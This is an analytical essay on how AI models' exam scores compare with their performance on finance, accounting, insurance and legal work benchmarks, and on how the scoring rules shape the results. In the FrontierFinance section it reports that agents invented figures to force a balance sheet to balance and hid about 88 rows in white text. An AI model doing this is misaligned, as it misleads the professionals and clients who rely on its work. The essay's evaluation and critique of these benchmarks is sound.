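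Scores also varied with the origin of the questions. On practice tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 80 on both North American and British material but 61 on material from the 13 other associations, which include those of China, Japan, Germany and Brazil. Chen and colleagues attribute such differences to local regulation. But on case questions GPT-5.5 did best on those from the 13 associations, scoring 74, compared with 55 on North American and 43 on British cases. If unfamiliar rules were the main obstacle, its case scores for the 13 associations should have been lower too.

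The mix of tasks explains some of the variation. Kimi K2.6 scored 38 on North American practice tasks and 71 on British ones. But 80% of the North American tasks are spreadsheet tasks, which Kimi does poorly everywhere, while 72% of the British tasks are in R. The best model can still depend on where the work comes from. Gemini 3.1 Pro led by more than six points on the North American practice tasks, and GPT-5.5 led on the British ones and on the rest.

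### How far the actuarial results reach

All three parts of INS-ActBench come from exam papers. The practice tasks come with the data and have a numerical answer, whereas an actuary who sets reserves may first have to find out why two systems give different figures for last year's claims. The study therefore compares two kinds of exam material, one closer to work than the other. The gap could be wider still on real work, but this design cannot measure that.

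The format also put the models at a disadvantage. The prompts asked for a single block of code with no explanation, and the researchers ran it afterwards, so the models could not spot a wrong total and fix it as a person using a spreadsheet can. An agent that could run its code and read the result might close some of the gap on practice, but probably less of the gap on cases, where the work is reading.

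Contamination is a smaller worry here. GPT-5.5 scored 94.5 on knowledge questions published in May 2026 and 93.2 on older ones, and the results for Claude and Gemini were similarly close. The team checked only the knowledge part, arguing that it had heavily rewritten the other two parts.

The models answered all 12,050 questions and the people only 300, so chance in which questions were picked could move a human score by several points. This matters more for the models' nine-point lead on knowledge than for the people's leads of 16 and 23 points. The comparison also depends on which people are tested, as it did for GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), a study of agents that build financial models, 55 people attempted the agents' tasks with the same inputs. Senior analysts averaged 88, junior analysts 66 and finance students 43, and the best agent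 scored 53.

### Law

*LegalScope* reports high overall correlations between scores on exam questions and on Chinese cases, but here too the correlation is weaker among the top models. For the nine models with the best exam scores, the rank correlation with case scores is only about 0.2. Three versions of Google's Gemini Flash scored about 85 on the exam questions and 73 on the cases, while GPT-5.5 at its medium setting scored 80 on the exam questions and 91 on the cases.

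GPT-5.5 was also the grader, which complicates the comparison. Two practising lawyers scored the models' answers to ten of the case prompts without knowing which model had written them. Their scores agreed only weakly with the automatic ones, with a correlation of 0.31 across individual answers. The lawyers gave GPT-5.5 at its high setting 78, compared with the automatic grader's 93 on the full set, and they gave one of the Gemini Flash versions 85. An automatic grader that gave higher scores to answers in its own model family's style would distort the order in this way.

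The exam is still a poor guide to the best models when lawyers' scores replace the automatic ones. Among the top nine models, the correlation between exam scores and lawyers' scores is about 0.1, though on only ten prompts.

The case prompts were also easier to work from than a lawyer's file, because each one summarized the facts and named the side to argue. Models still cited irrelevant statutes, left out conditions such as fault or causation, and added evidence that was not in the record. *LexRubric*, a separate Chinese study, found that most strong models did better on judicial exam questions than on requests for legal advice.

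### Noticing what the problem is

Exam questions usually make clear what they are about, but at work somebody has to notice what the problem is. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models notice, using 223 tasks based mostly on real incidents in areas such as acquisitions, salary negotiations and fraud. The model receives the documents and a request for a piece of work, with no hint about the problem. Another model then checks the work against 15 yes-or-no criteria. Five are mandatory, and the task scores zero if the work fails any of them.

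One task asks for a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer who has driven colleagues away. The documents mention that he once sued a former employer for wrongful dismissal and that he alone understands three critical systems. The plan may therefore end up as evidence in court, and the mandatory criteria reflect this. For example, he must be able to meet every goal on his own, since otherwise he could blame uncooperative colleagues. All the leading models wrote ordinary plans with shared and subjective goals and scored zero.

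The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 61 of the 219 tasks it completed, or 27.9%. On the tasks it failed, it still met about 60% of the criteria for thoroughness. A manager who judged that work by how polished it looked might well have accepted it. The models also failed on different tasks. At least one of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 passed 82 tasks, but both passed only 26 of those.

The low pass rate is partly due to the scoring rule. A model that met each mandatory criterion 77% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all five on about 27% of tasks. There is no human baseline, so nobody knows how many of these tasks an experienced manager would pass. The models date from early 2026.

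Maloo also writes that the models can explain the relevant ideas, such as conflicts of interest, when asked directly, but the study reports no test of this. Such a test would make KWBench a direct comparison of exam knowledge and its use. The missing experiment, which Maloo identifies, is to rerun the same tasks with a hint about the type of problem. Without it, the results show that models often miss the point of a task, but not whether good exam scores would have predicted better performance.

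### Trading

Stock trading is an attractive test because market prices determine the score. In *StockBench*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models a simulated $100,000 each to trade 20 large American stocks over 82 trading days, from March to June 2025. They ran each model three times and averaged the results. Buying equal amounts of all 20 stocks and holding them would have earned 0.4%.

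The abstract reports that most models struggled to beat this strategy, and that strong results on financial questions do not necessarily carry over to trading. The paper gives little support for either statement. Eight of the 13 models earned more than the strategy's 0.4%, with a best return of 2.5%, and all 13 had smaller losses from their peak than the strategy did. The team did not test the models on financial questions, and relied on other work for the premise that models do well on such questions.

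The rankings were also unstable. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, came last from January to April 2025, when the market fell, and first from May to August, when it rose. Its returns had a standard deviation of 3.9 points between runs, while the average returns of the best and worst models were only 5.3 points apart.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) compared models' trading returns with their standing on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers. In the study, 21 models managed portfolios on live prices for 50 trading days in 2025. The rank correlation between leaderboard score and return was 0.05 for American stocks. On Polymarket, where people bet on events, it was −0.38, and 17 of the 21 models lost money. LMArena measures general appeal, not financial knowledge, so these results are weak evidence about finance exams.

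Returns over a few months also depend heavily on chance, which no test can predict. As with supervisors' ratings, a test's observed correlation with an outcome cannot be expected to exceed the square root of that outcome's reliability. If the reliability of a 50-day ranking were 0.1, even a perfect measure of trading skill would correlate with it at only about 0.32. Weak correlations between exam scores and trading returns are therefore poor evidence against exams.

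*Investor's Last Exam* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates skill from luck somewhat better, and tests current models. It gave eleven systems 86 investment analysis assignments, with access only to documents published before a cutoff date. The systems ranked very similarly on gathering and reconciling evidence and on building forecasts, with a correlation of 0.88 computed from the published scores. The scores were far apart, with GPT-6 Astra getting 79 on evidence and 53 on forecasts, although the two sets of tasks have different rubrics.

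Agreement was much weaker when the researchers turned the forecasts into simulated trades. Across the ten systems with trading results, the rank correlation between overall score and return was 0.45. Tencent's Hunyuan 4 Preview had the highest return, 8.5%, but only the sixth-best overall score. The trades came from 20 assignments on eleven companies, so luck must account for some of these results.

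In the Tesla assignment, three systems earned every point for their supporting analysis and none for the outcome, because their forecasts of deliveries, revenue and margin were all wrong. Jiang and colleagues note that past data can support several plausible assumptions about demand and prices, and that correct arithmetic based on a wrong assumption still produces a wrong forecast.

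## Tests built from finance, accounting and insurance work

Even the practice tasks in INS-ActBench came from exam papers. Other researchers have practitioners write tasks based on the work they do.

### How a work-task benchmark is made

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from work across a large part of the American economy. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. The 44 occupations include accountants and auditors.

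The team then recruited professionals with 14 years of experience on average. Each professional turned a piece of real work into a task with a request, the files needed, and the finished product. A task takes an expert about seven hours, though a few take weeks. After several rounds of review, the team had 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and published 220 of them, five per occupation.

To score a model, another expert in the same occupation read the request and ranked unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by the professional. Each comparison took over an hour. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the expert judged the model's work at least as good as the professional's. Each model received nine verdicts on every public task, nearly 2,000 in total. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models often used dashes. Experts who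 judged the same pair agreed 71% of the time.

In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Fortune (2025) reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December. By April 2026 OpenAI was listing 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures all count ties in the model's favour. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the public leaderboard also reports wins alone, a stricter measure.

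These scores pool all 44 occupations. Only five of the public tasks cover accounting, far too few for an accounting firm to estimate a score for its own field.

OpenAI's more recent launch tables, in *GPT-6 Astra*, have no GDPval score. The current ranking on the public tasks comes from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which compares models with one another using Elo ratings. The gap between two models' ratings gives the odds that judges prefer one model's work to the other's. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has a fixed rating of 1600, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, so judges should prefer Claude's work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. The next two models, Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro, are within 10 points of the lead, which is less than the margin of error of about 26 points.

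Patwardhan and colleagues had expected this kind of change. They wrote that stronger models could replace the human baseline as scores rose, so that the test would never saturate. But a firm can no longer learn from the current ranking how the models' work compares with a professional's, only how the models rank against each other.

GDPval also leaves out much of the job. Each request contains the full context, and the model answers once and cannot ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. The tasks also exclude work that depends on personal data, a company's own software or conversations with other people. This excludes most insurance claims handling, because claims files contain a lot of personal data and are usually kept in the insurer's own system.

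Even a very high score is weak evidence that the work is fit to use, because an expert who prefers the model's memo to the professional's may think that neither should go to a client.

### How much a few points matter

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer tasks. Each of the 25 tasks requires a financial model, a spreadsheet that forecasts a company's accounts to help value the company or judge whether it can repay its debts. In one task, a private equity firm is considering buying the video game maker Electronic Arts, partly with borrowed money. The agent has to collect the figures from regulatory filings, build linked forecasts and a debt schedule, and write up the deal in slides.

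Finance professionals did ten of the tasks from scratch, and experts graded their spreadsheets along with those of two agents. Following the rubric, the experts took off more points for mistakes that would take longer to repair. They also noted which spreadsheets were so flawed that starting again would be quicker.

| | Professionals | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (%) | 77.2 | 70.9 | 61.8 |
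| Lowest score (%) | 67.6 | 49.2 | 35.3 |
| Tasks on which it beat the professional | | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Spreadsheets quicker to rebuild than to fix | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Average hours per task | 18.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Krumdick and colleagues argue that even a gap of about 6% is "a critical threshold in professional utility". The cells of a financial model depend on one another, so one wrong reference can cause errors in thousands of them. Many of the agents' faults also made their spreadsheets impossible to check or update. Agents typed in fixed numbers where formulas belonged, and in a spreadsheet full of fixed numbers, the forecasts would not change if a banker changed the interest rate. Agents also invented figures to make a balance sheet balance, and one built about 88 hidden rows in white text to imitate a standard spreadsheet function.

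The argument is convincing for Claude Opus 4.6, whose drafts were mostly beyond repair. It is weaker for GPT-5.4, the model with the six-point gap, because GPT-5.4 needed only one more rebuild than the professionals did. That gap is also uncertain. Across the ten tasks it ranged from 28 points in the professional's favour, on the company Rackspace, to almost 8 in GPT-5.4's, and with that much variation, ten tasks are too few to rule out a gap of zero. Without Rackspace, the average gap falls below four points.

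The professionals also had weaknesses, mainly in judgement. Some assumed a cost would stay at the same percentage of sales, or used a short historical average despite a visible trend.

An analyst might want GPT-5.4's spreadsheets as drafts, although a bank could not send them to clients. Eight of the ten were worth fixing, and the model produced each one in about an hour. How many of the 17 hours the analyst would save depends on how long it takes to check and fix them. Both models are several months old, and newer ones may do better.

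The team also tried a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the grader. Its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.62 when it used the detailed rubric and at 0.20 when it had only a rough guideline. Even with the rubric it was too generous, giving GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5 over all 25 tasks, while the experts gave it 70.9 on the ten they graded. A reader who saw only the automatic scores would conclude that the agent was well ahead of the professionals.

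### Accounting tasks with and without accountants

Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce data for AI developers, has built a family of benchmarks called APEX. Epoch AI describes one of them, APEX-Agents, as 480 tasks divided equally among investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, set in 33 simulated workplaces that average more than 160 files each. The accounting benchmark in the same family is more useful for understanding what scores mean, because Mercor later gave accountants simplified versions of its tasks.

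*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) uses ten fictional companies at month-end close, when accountants record the month's activity, check that separate records agree and explain any differences. Accounting experts wrote 160 tasks. The requests are short and do not explain the method, and the agent usually has to find the right files, seven or eight on average. The experts planted contradictions in the files and kept a list of them.

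The best of nine models, Claude Fable 5, had a criteria pass rate of 56.4%. Each model tried each task eight times, and no model met every criterion on all eight attempts for more than 2.6% of the tasks. Most of the failures the team examined in the top three models came from faulty reasoning, and far fewer came from missing information. For example, a model might find a discrepancy early and then leave it out of the final journal entry.

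Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, contrast this with accounting exams, on which GPT-4 had averaged 85% three years earlier. They also write that the best models complete "just over half of the work that a professional would". The 56.4% score does not support that claim, because 100% corresponds to the reference answer that experts prepared along with the rubric, and the score does not show how an accountant would do under the same conditions as the models.

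Mercor's next study suggests that most accountants would score far below 100%. For *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years of experience. They did four month-end tasks simplified from APEX-Accounting. The tasks required them to search a company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. They scored about 37% on average, with individual scores from 0% to about 90%, and most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

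Scores on these tasks rose quickly. GPT-4o scored close to zero, OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%. Barton had planned to measure how much a model would help accountants, but a newer model already had a perfect score on its own, so a combined team could not score higher.

Each criterion met cost $10.35 for the accountants, at the median American wage for the job, and $0.21 for the model. This 49-fold difference is partly because the accountants met so few criteria. If they had met all of them in the same time, they would still have cost about 18 times as much per criterion. A firm would also have to pay for someone to check the model's tables, at least until it trusted them.

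GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored higher on the study's tasks than Claude Fable 5 did on the full benchmark, where the leading model met barely half the criteria. The study's tasks must therefore be much easier for models. People still found them hard, as the task writers had predicted. They expected a junior accountant to score about 30% and a mid-career accountant about 55%.

Barton attributes the results to how the tasks were written. They began as attempts to defeat models, so their writers kept adding realistic but easily overlooked requirements that depended on one another, and one missed number could ruin the whole score. A program that reads every file closely and never tires has a large advantage on such tasks. The accountants also lacked the colleagues and history with the company that they could normally rely on. The tasks did not cover talking to clients, asking the right questions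 or building up knowledge of the business. Barton concludes that accountants are not fully replaceable, though the results point to large productivity gains in the profession.

That caution seems right, but the result is still strong. Searching files and following detailed instructions is part of accounting, and current models do it far better and more cheaply than these 12 people did. The study is weak evidence about accountants in general because it covers only four tasks, and the accountants worked without the colleagues and background knowledge that would have helped them most.

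### Problems the client did not mention

Professionals are also paid to notice what the client has missed. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests for this in tax work, with 50 assignments and 1,789 files. In one assignment, Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax.

American homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Both of Anna's dates satisfy the rule, but she stops qualifying after the end of August 2027, when she will have been away for three years. If the sale falls through and she needs a few more months to find another buyer, she could miss this deadline and owe much more tax. OpenAI's Astra did not mention the deadline in any of five attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Opus mentioned it in all five.

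An exam question on the same rule would give a date and ask whether the seller qualifies. The agent that missed the deadline could have answered that question, since it had applied the rule correctly to both dates.

In another assignment, a company that services industrial silos believes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log shows crews working in five states. Agents that volunteer more information can also make more mistakes. In a third assignment, Claude Opus 5.5 told a separating couple that they were not legally married and built a retirement plan on that unverified assumption.

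The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, so on a rubric with 20 criteria it can miss only one, and work that fails may still be useful. The score doesn't show how often a tax adviser would pass, and the accounting study gives reason to doubt that the figure would be close to 100%.

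Both companies have a commercial interest in these tests. Surge AI sells data for training and testing models, and Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* advertises ready-made datasets with more than 50,000 tasks. A test that the best models fail helps sell the data that might improve them. This is a reason to look closely at how the companies choose their tasks and pass marks, but not to dismiss the results. Mercor checked its automatic grader against experts, who agreed with it on 97% of criteria. It also published the study in which a model beat licensed accountants, though Barton writes that the company considered withholding it for fear that people would misread it.

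### Underwriting and claims

Underwriters decide which customers an insurer accepts and on what terms. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes UNDERWRITE, a test built around a fictional insurer of small businesses. The agent assists an underwriter, played by another language model, who reveals at most two facts about the applicant at a time. The agent can also read the insurer's guidelines and search its database. Qualified underwriters helped design the system and rejected tasks they found unrealistic.

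The 300 tasks cover decisions such as whether to consider an applicant and what policy limits to offer. Some require several steps. To determine whether an applicant counts as a small business, the agent has to look up the applicant's industry code, convert it to an older version of the classification, check whether the official threshold for that code uses revenue or number of employees, and ask the underwriter for that figure.

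The team tested thirteen models from 2025, which scored from 30% to about 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first, and GPT-5 tied for second with 83%. When the team required the right answer on each of up to four attempts, these two models' success rates fell by roughly 20%. Current models would probably score higher.

For anyone choosing a model by its exam results, the most useful finding is that some small models made many more mistakes when the insurer's own rules were surprising. The team had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how surprising each correct answer was. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was nearly always right when the answer was unsurprising, but only 66% of the time when it was most surprising. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped only from 92% to 88%. In 58% to 66% of the product tasks, two small OpenAI models recommended products that are common elsewhere in the industry but that the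 fictional insurer does not sell.

Licensing exams test knowledge that the whole industry shares. A model can answer every exam question correctly and still give wrong answers at an insurer whose rules are unusual. An insurer would learn more about a model's usefulness for underwriting by testing it on the insurer's own guidelines, especially those that differ from normal practice.

A larger and more recent test, *InsClaimBench* (2026), covers claims handling with 3,780 motor, property and health claims. Researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities worked with claims experts to break policies and regulations into small rules, such as whether the customer deliberately withheld information. The experts also set out how the results of checking these rules combine into a decision and an amount. A language model then wrote the claim files.

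The six models decided correctly whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases. When the amount also had to be right, the range was 48% to 73%. Scoring only the yes-or-no decision therefore misses large differences in how often the models get the amount right, which affects what the insurer pays. Medical claims were the hardest type for every model. Kimi K2.6 made the right decision on 87% of motor claims and 70% of medical ones.

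The rule judgements resemble exam questions because the model decides whether a single rule holds. Models answered up to 95.5% of them correctly. But a claim involves about 23 of these rules, and if mistakes fell at random, a model with that accuracy would get all 23 right only about 35% of the time (0.955^23). The best model managed 36.9%. An insurer that saw only the 95.5% figure would badly overestimate how often the whole assessment is right.

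The researchers also changed one fact in a claim to see whether the models would adjust. When this should have reversed a judgement the model had originally got right, such as the cause of the loss, the model failed to reverse it 29% to 40% of the time. Some claims ended with the right payment despite mistakes in the steps leading to it, which would matter if the customer asked the insurer to explain its decision.

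Four claims experts reviewed about a tenth of the claim families. They made the right decision in 96.8% of cases and had the right amount in 96.3%, both well above the models' results. Their results on individual rules are puzzling, though. They judged 94.0% of rules correctly and got every rule right in 92.5% of cases, which would mean that they got most of the rules wrong in the few cases where they made any mistake on them.

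The claims are also tidier than real ones. The language model wrote evidence that settles every rule one way or the other, so the test does not measure whether a model can spot a missing document. All the material is text, with no photographs of, for example, a damaged roof. Each model answered a series of separate requests instead of working through the file as an agent, so it could not check its decision against its earlier judgements. Agents with tools might do better on the calculations, but on real claims they would also have to handle problems that the test leaves out, such as missing documents.

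### Scores that are too low or too high

A work-task score can understate what a model would do for a firm. Barton compares the tasks in such benchmarks to exam questions written to challenge the best students. Spending limits can also hold scores down. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria in APEX-Accounting with a budget of $1 per task and 55.2% with a budget of $50. Under the larger budget it used about $32 per attempt, which a firm might gladly pay for a reconciliation that takes an accountant half a day. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored almost as well for about $5, so a buyer's impression of the two models would depend heavily on the budget used to compare them.

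Scores can also overstate readiness, usually because requests supply all the context, automatic graders are lenient or partly correct work earns credit. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) measured the same audit work in three ways, with quite different results. Eleven models each attempted 45 audit tasks eight times. Every model scored above 85% with partial credit. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, met all the criteria on 69% of its attempts, and did so on all eight attempts for 20 of the 45 tasks (44%).

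The model's failures cluster in certain tasks. If they fell at random across tasks, a model with an all-pass rate of 69% would succeed eight times in a row on only about 5% of them. Instead, it succeeded on all eight attempts at 20 of the 45 tasks, and on a little under half of its attempts at the other 25. An audit firm that could tell in advance which kind of task it had could give the model the first kind with only spot checks and have staff review the second closely. To learn which tasks are which, the firm would have to run the model several times on its own past audits, because 45 benchmark tasks are too few to cover the variety of its clients.

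## Tests built from legal work

The audit results above depended on the scoring rule. The rule matters even more in law, because a rubric can have as many as 60 criteria and a nearly complete memo can fail for missing one.

### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas, with more than 75,000 rubric criteria. The team split real client matters into jobs that a partner would hand to an associate. The agent gets the files for a matter and an instruction of about fifty words, and it has to produce a document that a partner could review.

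In one task, a fictional buyer is about to acquire Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. Some contracts contain change-of-control clauses, which take effect when a company gets a new owner. The agent has to find these clauses, rate the risk each one poses to the deal and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The files include eight important contracts and other documents that may be irrelevant. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine issues planted in the files. For example, the memo must point out that a licence would stop being exclusive after the sale, and it must add up the total financial exposure. The agent passes only if the memo meets all 57 criteria.

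Later that month, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported scores on a private set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest all-pass rate, 7.1%. Two older Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, passed 5.4% and 4.2% of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 passed 2.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash less than 1%. Opus 4.7 took about 22 minutes and cost about $51 per task.

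Grupen and colleagues concluded that firms should use several models because a different one led in each of three groups of practice areas, but the data hardly support this. The private set has 120 tasks, so GPT-5.5's score of 2.1% amounts to two or three passes, and any lead it had within a group rests on no more than those. They also found that agents that checked and then revised a draft had all-pass rates 1.5 points higher on average. That is a large difference when the best score is 7%, but Opus 4.7 was also the model that corrected itself most, so the difference may come from the model rather than from the revision.

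### From 96% of the criteria to 27% of the tasks

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, ran 44 models on an updated version of the private set. According to its *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest all-pass rate as of 19 November, at 27.1%, and met 96.3% of the criteria.

The two figures are compatible because each task has many criteria. The public tasks average about 60 (75,000 / 1,250). If the private tasks are similar, and a model has a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion regardless of how it does on the others, it will meet all 60 criteria on about 10% of tasks (0.963^60). To meet them all on 90% of tasks, it would need a 99.8% chance of meeting each one.

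Gemini 4 Argon passed 27%, well above the 10% expected if failures were independent, so its failures must be concentrated in some tasks. One likely reason is that several criteria depend on the same discovery. Each planted issue in the Crestview task accounts for four to nine criteria, and an agent that overlooks a contract can fail all of them. Some tasks are also much easier than others. Averaged over all 44 models, the all-pass rate on energy and natural resources tasks was 30.5%, higher than the best model's rate on the whole set. Differences in rubric length would also raise the all-pass rate. If half the tasks had 30 criteria and half had 90, the same 96.3% pass rate per criterion would give an all-pass rate of 18% even if failures were independent.

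The strict rule separates the strong models more than the lenient one does. The eight models that met the most criteria met between 94.6% and 96.3% of them, but their all-pass rates range from 16.3% to 27.1%. Small gaps at the top of the ranking still mean little, because a score near 27% on 120 tasks has a standard error of about four points. Meta's Muse Ember came second with 25.0%, two or three tasks behind Gemini 4 Argon, and cost $0.12 per task compared with $10.55 for Gemini.

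All-pass scores are also very sensitive to faults in the rubric. For the November version, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could satisfy. Each had made its task impossible to pass, which may have affected as many as 17 of the 120 tasks (14%). These faults would have lowered the criteria pass rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Vals AI also repaired the software that runs the agents, so the rise from 7% in May to 27% in November is partly due to changes in the test.

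### Can a lawyer use a draft that fails?

Grupen and colleagues defend the rule by pointing out that a deal report that identifies eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the price or surface after the deal has closed. In an earlier study, however, Vals AI suggested that a tool scoring slightly below a lawyer could still be valuable if lawyers refined its output instead of starting from scratch.

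Which view is right depends on how hard the faults are to find. Gemini 4 Argon missed 3.7% of the criteria, or about 2.2 per task if a task has 60. Since 27% of its drafts missed none, the others missed about three each on average. A lawyer might need only minutes to fix three points in a memo, but doesn't know which three need fixing. If the lawyer has to reread every contract to be sure that no clause is missing, the draft saves writing time but little reading time.

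The all-pass rule also ignores the type of fault. The criteria cover formatting choices as well as facts, deadlines and dollar amounts, and a memo fails if it misses any one of them. A firm would therefore learn more from a list of the criteria a model missed than from the model's all-pass rate. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) adds that Harvey, a dominant vendor in this market, chose what counts as good legal work in the benchmark. Neither Harvey's results nor those of Vals AI include a score for human lawyers, so they don't show how often an associate's first draft would meet every criterion.

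### Adding a check for false statements

A memo can meet every criterion and still contain something untrue. When Thomson Reuters (2026), a competitor of Harvey, presented its own benchmark, it similarly pointed out that an answer can cite a real authority that does not support the claim, and that yes-or-no criteria can hide this failure.

Artificial Analysis worked with Harvey to close this gap. In its *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, three models grade each document against the rubric, and a further check compares the document with the files the agent received. The task scores zero if the document contains a material hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead the reader on a point of substance. The table compares five models under this rule and under Vals AI's rule.

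| | Vals AI: criteria met (%) | Vals AI: tasks passed (%) | Artificial Analysis: criteria met (%) | Artificial Analysis: tasks passed (%) | Artificial Analysis: material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 96.1 | 23.3 | 95.5 | 13.1 | 0.62 |
| Muse Wonder | 96.0 | 23.8 | 95.1 | 10.0 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7 | 21.3 | 91.2 | 9.4 | 0.36 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6 | 16.3 | 93.8 | 15.0 | 0.06 |
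| Claude Fable 5.2 | | 5.0 | 91.0 | 7.2 | 0.75 |

GPT-6.2 Astra is fourth of these five under the Vals AI rule and first under the other. It still meets fewer criteria than the two Muse models, but it makes about a tenth as many misleading statements. The two set-ups also differ in their judges and in how they run the agents, so the check may not explain the whole change. Astra for Law, a version of the same OpenAI model with a built-in legal search index, passed the most tasks under the stricter rule, at 20.8%. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model in the top fifteen, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and passed only 8.9% of tasks.

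### Why did Claude Fable 5.2 score 5%?

Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of general ability, but the model tied for 35th of 44 in the Vals AI run. Something about the Vals AI test may have lowered its score, so this result alone isn't enough to conclude that general ability matters little in legal work.

Refusals are one possible explanation. Anthropic's safeguards make Fable models decline some requests, mostly about biology and cybersecurity. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that a tester can then either pass the request to an older Claude model or count the task as failed. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that model's LAB score both ways, as 6.67% with the older models' help and 5.83% without, a difference of one task in 120. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 on LAB in July, the older model took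 over on only one task. Unless Fable 5.2 refuses far more legal work than its predecessors did, refusals explain very little.

The judges are also an unlikely cause. Vals AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Artificial Analysis used GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 and found that judges barely favoured models from their own family. Fable 5.2 scored poorly with both panels, each of which included a Claude model. More time to reason raised its pass rate only from 6.4% of tasks at the medium setting to 7.2% at the maximum.

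Fable models do not generally do badly under all-pass scoring. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) also gives no partial credit, and Fable 5.1 came fourth of 94 models on it, with 55.3%. The agent has to find the relevant American law itself in that test, whereas LAB supplies a fixed set of files.

The remaining explanation is that Fable 5.2's documents are less complete and less accurate on this kind of task. In the Artificial Analysis run, it missed 9% of the criteria, about five in a 60-criterion rubric, and averaged 0.75 material hallucinations per task, compared with 0.06 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The cause is unclear. Its predecessor, Fable 5, led the first version of the same leaderboard with 14.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), but that version used a single judge and did not check for hallucinations. A firm that picked the top general model for this work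 in November would have chosen badly, though one model's results on 120 tasks are weak evidence for a broader rule.

### PRBench: partial credit in law and finance

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) has a more lenient scoring rule and covers finance as well as law. For the benchmark, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions, 600 in finance and 500 in law, based on their own work and on what clients ask them. The team discouraged questions that resembled an exam. Some finance questions are about how to allocate investment when interest rates jump, or how to structure a cross-border acquisition. The model replies in a chat and does not have to produce a finished document, so PRBench falls between an exam and a work-task benchmark.

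Each question has a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. An essential point might add 9 points, while a serious error that the expert anticipated might subtract 9. On the full set, the best 2025 scores were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law, out of 1. On the hard subsets, GPT-5 Pro had the highest scores, with 0.39 in finance and 0.37 in law.

The abstract gives those last two figures, which make the models look worse than they are. Akyürek and colleagues picked the hard questions by averaging the scores of the models they were testing and keeping the half with the lowest results, so the set was bound to produce low scores. There is also no human baseline, so a score of 0.39 does not show how far a model falls short of a financial adviser.

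In finance, models did relatively badly on criteria that required them to show their work so a reader could check how they reached a figure. Web search did not reliably help. On the hard finance questions, it raised o3's score slightly, from 0.336 to 0.347, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.266 to 0.207, because models relied on what they found instead of putting together a coherent answer.

Scale AI, which built the test, publishes newer scores for the law questions on its *PRBench Legal* leaderboard. Muse Spark 1.3 leads with 61.2 out of 100, followed by Muse Spark Open with 59.8 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 58.8. These scores should be compared with the 0.50 on the full set, because the leaderboard lists GPT-5 Pro at 49.9. Progress since 2025 is therefore about 11 points, not the 24 suggested by a comparison with the hard subset.

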